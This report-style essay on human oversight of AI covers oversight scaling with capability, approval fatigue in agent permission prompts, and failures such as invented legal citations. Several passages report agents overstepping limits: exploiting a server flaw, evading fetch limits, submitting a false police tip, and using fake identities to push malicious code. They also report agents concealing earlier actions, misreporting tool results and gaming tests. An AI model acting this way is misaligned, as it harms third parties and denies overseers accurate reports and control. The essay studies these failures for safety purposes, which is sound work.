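These ratings measure skill at one game, and that skill may improve faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as its general ability grows, and level off once it has mastered the game. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

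Oversight deteriorates faster when a model's skill at evading it rises more with each point of general ability. Suppose an overseer and a model start out equal, and the model then gains 400 Elo points of general ability. If its evasion skill rises by one point for each point of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 9%. If it rises by a quarter of a point, the gap is only 100 points and the overseer still wins 36% of the time.

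The slopes differed widely among the four games. In debate, stronger judges were more accurate, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In a game where one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it, the hiding model's rating rose faster than the inspector's, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. The other two games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a simulation of an AI trying to escape from its developer.

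Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of success for a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. With 400 points of general ability between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape simulation. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

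The players were all language models told to play a role, so the percentages are not forecasts for human reviewers. The slopes also have to be measured by experiment in each domain before the model can help predict how a method will cope with a more capable system there. Even within debate, the slopes changed with the questions, and on one set of yes-or-no questions stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

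### What would a study have to report?

Most studies of oversight report an average improvement, which is little help to someone with a different task. Xu and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points combines gains of 1.6 points on one source and 1.1 on another with no gain on the other six. Readers need separate results for each kind of task, including how often people were right when the AI was wrong, which is the most that any routing method could gain.

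They also need people's accuracy reported separately for when the AI was wrong and when it was right, which gives the detection rate and the false override rate. In Jain and colleagues' study, workers who saw only the evidence disagreed with 64% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 20.7% of its right ones. By the formula for error after review, people with those rates reduce errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the difficult sentences but only 12.3% of all the sentences. If the workers had reviewed all the sentences with the same rates, they would have added more errors than they removed.

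A study should also identify the conditions that made its method work, so that others can check for them. Routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Debate with a critic works only if the critic recognises errors that the judge misses and the judge checks the critic's claims. Testing reviewers with different amounts of practice and AI systems of different strengths would show how soon the method might need another test.

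The strongest evidence of transfer would come from developing a method on some domains and testing it, unchanged, on another. Xu and colleagues instead chose their thresholds using labelled questions from each source or group of sources, so even their small gain depended on already having correct answers from the new domain.

Without such evidence, an organisation can run a trial. To test routing, it needs correct answers only for the cases the AI is unsure about, since the others keep the AI's answer with or without routing. If people were really as far ahead of the AI as in Jain and colleagues' study, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the trial would need roughly 300 of these cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the study's rate of routing, the AI would have to process about 2,000 cases to find them. That is feasible for a company with one task that comes up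 often, but much harder for one whose staff use a model for hundreds of different tasks a few times each.

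## What changes when the reviewer must approve actions instead of answers?

Most people in the experiments so far judged an answer before anyone had acted on it. A radiologist who accepts a wrong mammogram score can still change her mind before anyone writes to the patient. An agent's output is an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and it takes effect as soon as the reviewer approves it.

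Many agents therefore ask for approval before acting. Anthropic built Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to request approval before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A veto over every step is harder to use well than a review of a finished report, even though it sounds stricter.

### One request at a time

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on the company's shared drive. The agent requests permission to list the files nobody has opened for three years, then to copy them to a cheaper storage service, then to delete the originals. Each request is reasonable, but if the copying failed halfway, approving the third destroys files. That request looks the same whether or not the copying worked, so to judge it, the manager has to remember the second request and check its result.

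Two actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Reading a list of customers is routine, and so is sending an error report to a supplier. But if an agent pastes the list into the report and sends it, it has leaked customer data. A manager who considered each request separately might have approved both.

The manager usually learns what happened from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Agents also sometimes misreport what a tool returned, so this one might report copying every file when the storage service had rejected some. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check it against evidence other than the model's account. The manager could count the files in the new location, but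 that takes much longer than clicking "approve".

A wrong approval matters more when the approved action can't be reversed. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code in seconds, but a company can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

The volume of material is also a problem. A full review would cover the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it chose, the settings it gave them and any messages it exchanged with other agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce all this faster than people can meaningfully review it.

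### Two hundred requests a day

A reviewer who receives 200 approval requests a day from one agent and spends 30 seconds on each will spend 100 minutes a day on them. Thirty seconds is enough to read about 125 words, which may cover the request but not the file it would change. If she runs five such agents at once, the requests take eight hours and 20 minutes a day, which leaves no time for her own job.

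Now suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful (an illustrative figure). She will see one every five working days, or about 50 a year. If she catches 70% of them, she lets 15 through. To let only one through a year, she must catch 98%. A company with 100 such reviewers would face 5,000 harmful requests a year and would have to catch 99.98% of them to let only one through. The medically trained reviewers in the experiments on narrow tools caught between 20% and 58% of errors.

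False overrides matter less here than in the formula for error after review, which counts all errors equally. Under that formula, a reviewer with a 70% detection rate does more good than harm only if she refuses fewer than one in 1,400 harmless requests. But refusing a harmless command often causes only a short delay. If one harmful action is as bad as 100 unnecessary refusals, she can refuse up to 7% of harmless requests, or 14 a day, and still do more good than harm. She can therefore be suspicious, but it is hard to stay that way when, on average, 999 harmless requests accompany each harmful one.

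### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

The 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review and with no review at all, because it doesn't show which 3% of requests users refused. People often quote it as proof that nobody is reading the requests, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic itself notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

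In a test that Anthropic ran, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked a steady share of the same commands throughout, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise and that the testers had become less attentive.

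Fatigue explains only part of the result, though. Even early in a session, testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason for them, and shorter sessions would not fix either problem.

If these figures held for the reviewer with 200 requests a day, and she handled all of them in one session, she would block 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, an average of 8%. She would stop about four of the year's 50 harmful requests. Even at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, she would spend about 61 hours on approvals for each harmful request she stopped.

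### How experienced developers oversee agents

Interviews give some idea of what people do instead of reading everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used agents for professional work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers chose heavy users because they expected that any difficulty these people had would be worse for others.

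The developers described four kinds of oversight. They configured the agent before giving it a task to control what it would do, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Much of their effort therefore came before there was anything to approve, whereas earlier research had mostly described oversight as reacting to an agent or checking its output.

Many developers also found it difficult to review code that an agent had written, and some took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and others treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, a phrase Mitchell and colleagues quote from the study. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect.

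Both shortcuts usually make sense, since a program that passes its tests is more likely to work than one that fails them. But a developer who relies on them can miss that the agent wrote code that passes the tests without doing the job, or that it departed from its plan when it met an obstacle.

The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 participants, partly because developers at other companies were wary of discussing confidential work. The study relies on what people said they did, so it can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

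### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues say that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. This damage is slower than tiredness, which a reviewer can relieve by taking a break.

Bainbridge argued that people's skills fade when a machine does the work. A beginner who relies on agents from the start may never acquire those skills. Most approval requests are routine, so users get used to deciding quickly, and people find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. By the time something goes wrong, the user may also have lost track of what the agent has done.

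Users of agents also have a stronger conflict of interest than Bainbridge's operators had. The person approving the requests is usually the one who wants the task finished, and every careful check delays her own work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the models if developers train them on careless approvals. Later agents would then be harder to supervise, and their supervisors would be less able to do it.

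The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so its claims are only as strong as the studies it cites. Its best-supported claim is that heavy use of AI or automation can reduce critical thinking, vigilance and skill, which several of those studies documented. Others found that people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. One study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the paper treats this as initial evidence, and writing an essay differs from approving a command.

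There is less evidence about agents specifically. It includes complaints from developers, one of whom called the work "stultifying", and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose study shares an author with this paper. The feedback loop through training is a prediction. Anthropic's figures are also inconclusive, because a decline within one session may disappear overnight. A direct test would measure the same reviewers' detection rates before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with those of colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves.

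### What stopped the agents?

Two organisations have published accounts of agents that took unauthorised actions, mostly while working through tests on their own. These accounts are useful because they describe which safeguards worked when nobody was approving each step.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

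In one case, Anthropic set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

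A false tip that Claude submitted about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide did no damage because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly 12 weeks later, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports. In another case, a model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them and nothing prevented it.

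Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of past transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often such actions happen. The review was still under way when the report came out.

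Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. If an agent responds to a refusal by looking for another route, the reviewer has to recognise the same bad idea in each new form, because a single mistaken approval lets the agent carry it out.

Anthropic had already added an automatic safeguard in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. An agent that fills in a form on a website it is supposed to visit does neither. In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that newer monitoring tools catch such behaviour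 reliably. Rijo writes that the new tools blocked every case in the report, which is a necessary test but an easy one, since the developers knew those cases in advance.

The other account comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. In July 2026 it gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

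In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

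Nothing blocked other actions. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. This behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. It shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need this instruction.

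AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that a person can stop a capable agent that is trying to deceive them. But the maintainer was in a far better position than someone clicking through requests. They could examine the whole proposed change, were responsible for the project, and gained nothing if the agent finished its task. A user approving each of the agent's steps would have seen requests to create an account or post a comment, many of them unremarkable.

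Still, nobody can estimate a detection rate from this one catch. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that detection after an incident "will not be enough". AISI (2026) has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

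### Fewer approvals in better places

Many of these problems come from asking people too often, so one remedy is to ask only when the answer matters. Suppose 190 of the reviewer's 200 daily requests are for actions that are easy to undo or that run inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can't affect anything else. If the agent asks only about the other ten, she can spend ten minutes on each in the same 100 minutes.

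If all the harmful requests were also among those ten, one request in 50 would be harmful instead of one in 1,000. If she caught 70% of them, she could wrongly refuse up to 1.4% of harmless requests before review did more harm than good, even if every error counted equally. That is 20 times the limit when she had to approve everything. She would also have time to check what the agent had done earlier and whether its account was true.

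Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting work, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That seems likely, but users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. Approving a plan also gives little protection if the agent can depart from it afterwards.

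Anthropic has gone further and replaced most individual approvals with a classifier that decides whether each action can go ahead. It made this "auto mode" the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. In the test with dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. If a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands also reviewed every command, and her misses were unrelated to the classifier's, she would spend 100 minutes a day to raise the share caught to about 90.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

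If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Those requests should be more worth the user's attention than the average one, because earlier actions have already looked suspicious.

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A full comparison would include the share of harmless commands that the classifier and the testers each blocked, and a test on kinds of dangerous command that the classifier's developers had not anticipated. However, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better on familiar dangers even if the test was biased in its favor.

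Sandboxes don't require anyone to recognise danger, but Anthropic describes them as "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Blocking an agent's internet access stops it from sending a false tip to the police, but also from looking anything up online.

Asking for fewer approvals works only if someone has correctly sorted the actions that need approval from those that don't. The form on the police website would have been easy to put in the wrong group, because sending it cost nothing, deleted nothing and needed no account. Sorting requires a list of the actions that matter, and for an agent that can use any website, that list is as hard to complete as a list of the agent's possible failures.

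Reviewing actions is much easier when the agent has a restricted job. Zhu and Cai suggest that a coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger model that clicks through an online account. They would let an agent do more only with evidence that its authority is limited, that someone will detect its failures and that people can recover from them. They also warn that a button that lets a person take over does not prove that the person is in control.

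## Which assumption failed in real deployments?

Outside experiments, reviewers may not know that a model produced the work they are reviewing. Court rulings, official inquiries and released letters describe a few failures in enough detail to ask the same questions about each. Was the task bounded? Could the reviewer have caught the error? Did people already know that models make this kind of mistake? Did anyone have the time and a reason to check the work?

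### Invented rulings in court filings

When lawyers ask a language model for earlier rulings that support their arguments, it sometimes invents them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving fabricated material, most of it filed by people representing themselves.

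That count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far.

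Britain has fewer known cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A barrister's list in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had reached 100 by late October, including suspected cases.

Writing a brief is an open-ended task, but whether a cited ruling exists is a yes-or-no question that a lawyer can look up in a minute or two. Lawyers are experts, and the problem of invented rulings has been notorious since 2023. By the standards of the experiments, this should be one of the easiest errors to catch.

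Lack of training doesn't seem to explain why lawyers miss invented material. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff, but he still filed a brief with invented quotations from real cases. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up.

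Incentives are a better explanation. If a lawyer bills $300 an hour and needs two minutes to look up each citation, checking a brief with 20 citations costs $200 of her time. Among the entries for American lawyers that record a sum of money, the median is $3,000. If she risked only that amount, checking would save her money on average only when skipping it carried more than a one-in-15 chance of a penalty. She also risks her reputation and sometimes her right to practise, and the largest recorded sum is about $110,000, so checking is usually still sensible. But she has a definite deadline and may never be penalised, and if the first 50 citations she checked were all genuine, checking the next one will feel like a waste of time.

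Courts have focused largely on what lawyers do after someone finds an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and made a similar point about early disclosure. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors, but does less to make them check before filing.

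Some reviewers also have very little time. In a Delaware case, the local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Specialist products can make checking seem unnecessary. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies carry this risk.

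Judges, who are supposed to be a further check, have also missed invented rulings. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. State* lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order, and the penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

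### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council considered whether supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, could attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police advised against it, mainly because of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. In a report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

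The Chief Inspector of Constabulary investigated at the Home Secretary's request. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), he reports that an interviewee from the force traced the match to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) adds that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

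Several people could have stopped the error. The police watchdog, the IOPC, is still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The silver commander, who led the operational planning, wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group's chair had asked for "robust" information, but the committee concluded that the group did not challenge the police enough.

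None of these people needed special expertise to look up Maccabi's past fixtures. This type of failure was well known by 2025, and the force's own ethics panel had discussed training for Copilot, according to The JC. But the report's readers had little reason to doubt a background detail that fitted what the force already believed. Both Cooke and the committee blamed confirmation bias. The police had also prepared the report in about a week, amid heavy public criticism of the ban.

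The senior officers apparently did not know that they were reading an AI system's output, so it would be misleading to say that the officers reviewed the system badly. The chief constable told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but noted that people inside the force already knew about Copilot by his second appearance.

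The group agreed on the original ban on 16 October, eight days before it considered the report, so the invented match did not cause the ban. The false claims about Amsterdam may have had more influence. Some of them were in a letter that the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October, and the committee believes an AI search supplied part of that letter. The police did not repeat these claims in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would still have had them in mind.

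Cooke also listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, not all of which can be attributed to Copilot. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and the chief constable later described the 5,000 figure as a "professional assumption". In a House of Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a speaker for the committee complained that the police had not cross-checked their information, "whether from AI or elsewhere".

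### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that helps enforce conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

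In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that it had proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the welfare system's code, and had set out the risks and safeguards. The department responsible for that system assessed the proposal and consented. At the end of the project, however, Deloitte's staff also used AI for two "publishing related tasks". They had it shorten a summary of a court case, and complete and format their source list and draft citations.

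The invented references came from this second use, formatting footnotes, which nobody had submitted for approval, probably because it seemed too trivial to assess. But a model that can complete a citation can also make one up, and someone who thinks of the job as formatting will tend to check the punctuation rather than whether the book exists.

Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and that they had reviewed this output. The review "corrected some errors", but not all. Six weeks later, in an apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". Both statements can be true if staff looked over the output without tracing every citation. Deloitte did not say how many errors the review had corrected. That number and the number missed would together have given a detection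 rate for real work, which is rarely measured.

Someone outside Deloitte found the mistakes, according to Rishniw's *Urgent response requested* (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm, and a newspaper sent questions to the department, which passed them on to Deloitte. The supposed author of two of the cited books had confirmed that she never wrote them. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article. The newspaper also complained that Deloitte had cited this article to support a point about software design, when it argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Checking that the article existed would not have revealed that problem.

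The department complained that Deloitte had at first described the errors as badly transcribed references without mentioning AI. It demanded repayment of the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte corrected the report and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, since its analysis of the code did not rely on the references as evidence. But the department pointed out that such errors also make readers doubt the parts they cannot check.

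### A case where someone looked

Review sometimes works in court because the other side benefits from finding a mistake. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York case in which lawyers found false AI-generated citations in another lawyer's filings. The judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and, in October 2026, ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the false citations.

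The lawyers who found these citations needed no skill that the person who wrote the filings lacked. They had a reason to look, and the court rewarded them for it. Few other workplaces have a reader with that incentive. A family doctor who receives a discharge letter wants to treat the patient and gains nothing from proving the hospital wrong. In the debate experiments, the second model is meant to act as the opposing lawyer.

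Even in this case, the check came after the lawyer had filed the citations. Checking them before filing would have avoided the problem, but when a lawyer deletes an invented ruling from a draft, there is no public record of it.

### What did generality add?

To separate the effects of generality from ordinary carelessness, we can ask what the same careless reviewer would have let through without a general-purpose model. In the West Midlands, that reviewer would have let through quite a lot. Confirmation bias also occurs without computers, and an organisation that accepts a senior officer's guess about the number of Dutch police will accept other unsupported claims too.

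A search of a conventional legal database can return an irrelevant ruling but not an invented one, so a lawyer who cited its results without reading them might misstate the law but would still be citing real cases. A language model can invent cases, so the same habit does more damage. Specialist legal products that hallucinate have the same weakness. It comes from generating text rather than from being general-purpose, so a model that wrote only legal briefs could have it too.

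The tools' generality was more directly responsible for their use outside the safeguards. A narrow tool for analysing code cannot format footnotes, so Deloitte's staff could not have switched it from the approved task to an unapproved one. With a general-purpose model, they only had to type a different request. In the West Midlands, someone used Copilot for research while the police force was still considering whether to authorise AI. In both cases, the tool's domain was unbounded in practice, regardless of which uses the organisation had approved.

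General-purpose models are also built into products that people use for other reasons, such as internet search. In November 2026 two High Court judges criticised a senior Crown prosecutor who had cited a case that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. A person who thinks she is reading search results may not realise that she is reading a model's answer and has to check it.

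Some uses also leave the reader with no source to look up. In an English assault case described by Bot Mutiny, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A judge can check the facts in such a statement, but cannot tell by reading it how much of the grief it expresses came from the software.

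### What can't these cases show?

In nearly all these cases the reviewer could have caught the error, but errors that are easy to catch are also more likely to become public. An invented book is easy to expose and embarrassing to explain, so it ends up in newspapers and judgments. If a model leaves the most important ruling out of a brief, the lawyer may lose without anyone discovering why. The errors that Relins and Birks worry about, which a reviewer could find only by redoing the analysis, are the least likely to appear in any database. The known cases therefore don't safely support the conclusion that expertise is rarely the problem and that people only need to try harder.

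In *Who checks the machine?*, Kumar (2026) reports checking 194 citations in 30 AI-generated research briefings. The links for 95 were broken, because the page had moved or had never existed. Another 50 led to sources that supported the claim, and 17 led to real sources whose content did not match the claim. The remaining 32 could not be checked or had no link. Someone who checked only whether the links worked would have missed 17 of the 112 known faults. The system that wrote these briefings had never opened a source, so models that search the web may do much better. This small audit also measured only the model's errors, since no reviewer had tried to catch them first.

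The legal database has no such denominator. According to Charlotin's page, it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. The 587 American entries involving lawyers could come from 1,000 filings with fabricated material, in which case courts noticed more than half of them, or from 100,000, in which case courts noticed fewer than one in 100. The rise from 14 entries in 2024 to 207 in 2025 is also ambiguous. Lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may have started using AI, or judges and opponents may have begun to look for fabrications.

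Successful reviews are even harder to count, because a colleague who finds a mistake can correct the draft without telling the public. Outsiders have more reason to publish the mistakes they find, so the fact that they exposed the errors in the West Midlands and Deloitte reports doesn't show that they are better reviewers. The number of similar reports that colleagues corrected before release is unknown.

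## Where does review still work, and what can restore it?

Review is more dependable when a program does the checking every time, because a busy person may not check. Lawyers keep filing invented court rulings, for example, even though anyone can look up whether a ruling exists. Where a program can't do the checking, an organisation has to address whichever assumption has failed. It can narrow the task, give the reviewer the expertise she lacks, or measure how many errors she misses, including kinds that nobody listed.

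### When a computer checks the proof

Each step of a mathematical proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI models write a proof in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. The kernel rejects an invalid step whatever caused the mistake and however convincing the argument sounds, so nobody needs a list of the ways a model can go wrong.

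On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

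They relied on four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the code matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Only the vetting required mathematical judgement, and the experts had to judge one short statement instead of 17 million lines.

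Proof checkers can have bugs too, and AI agents have become very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers added four more kernels after agents found bugs in the existing one. A false proof would have to get past all of them. One new kernel comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under close human supervision. Breitner, the supervisor, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

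### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its booking program never puts two meetings in one room at the same time. If the formal version accidentally covers only days with a single meeting, the proof will be valid but won't rule out any double bookings. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) treats such wrong or trivial statements as the most common failure when AI translates mathematics into Lean. It instructs the model to leave a gap in the proof rather than weaken the statement.

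A reader can also assume that Lean code covers more than it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, of 290 theorems that did come with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture came with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

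Even an expert may rely on a certificate without looking at it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a result that Yuen had wanted to prove since 2016. Yuen had not yet had time to read the proof but presumed it was correct, noting that "there's supposedly a Lean formalization".

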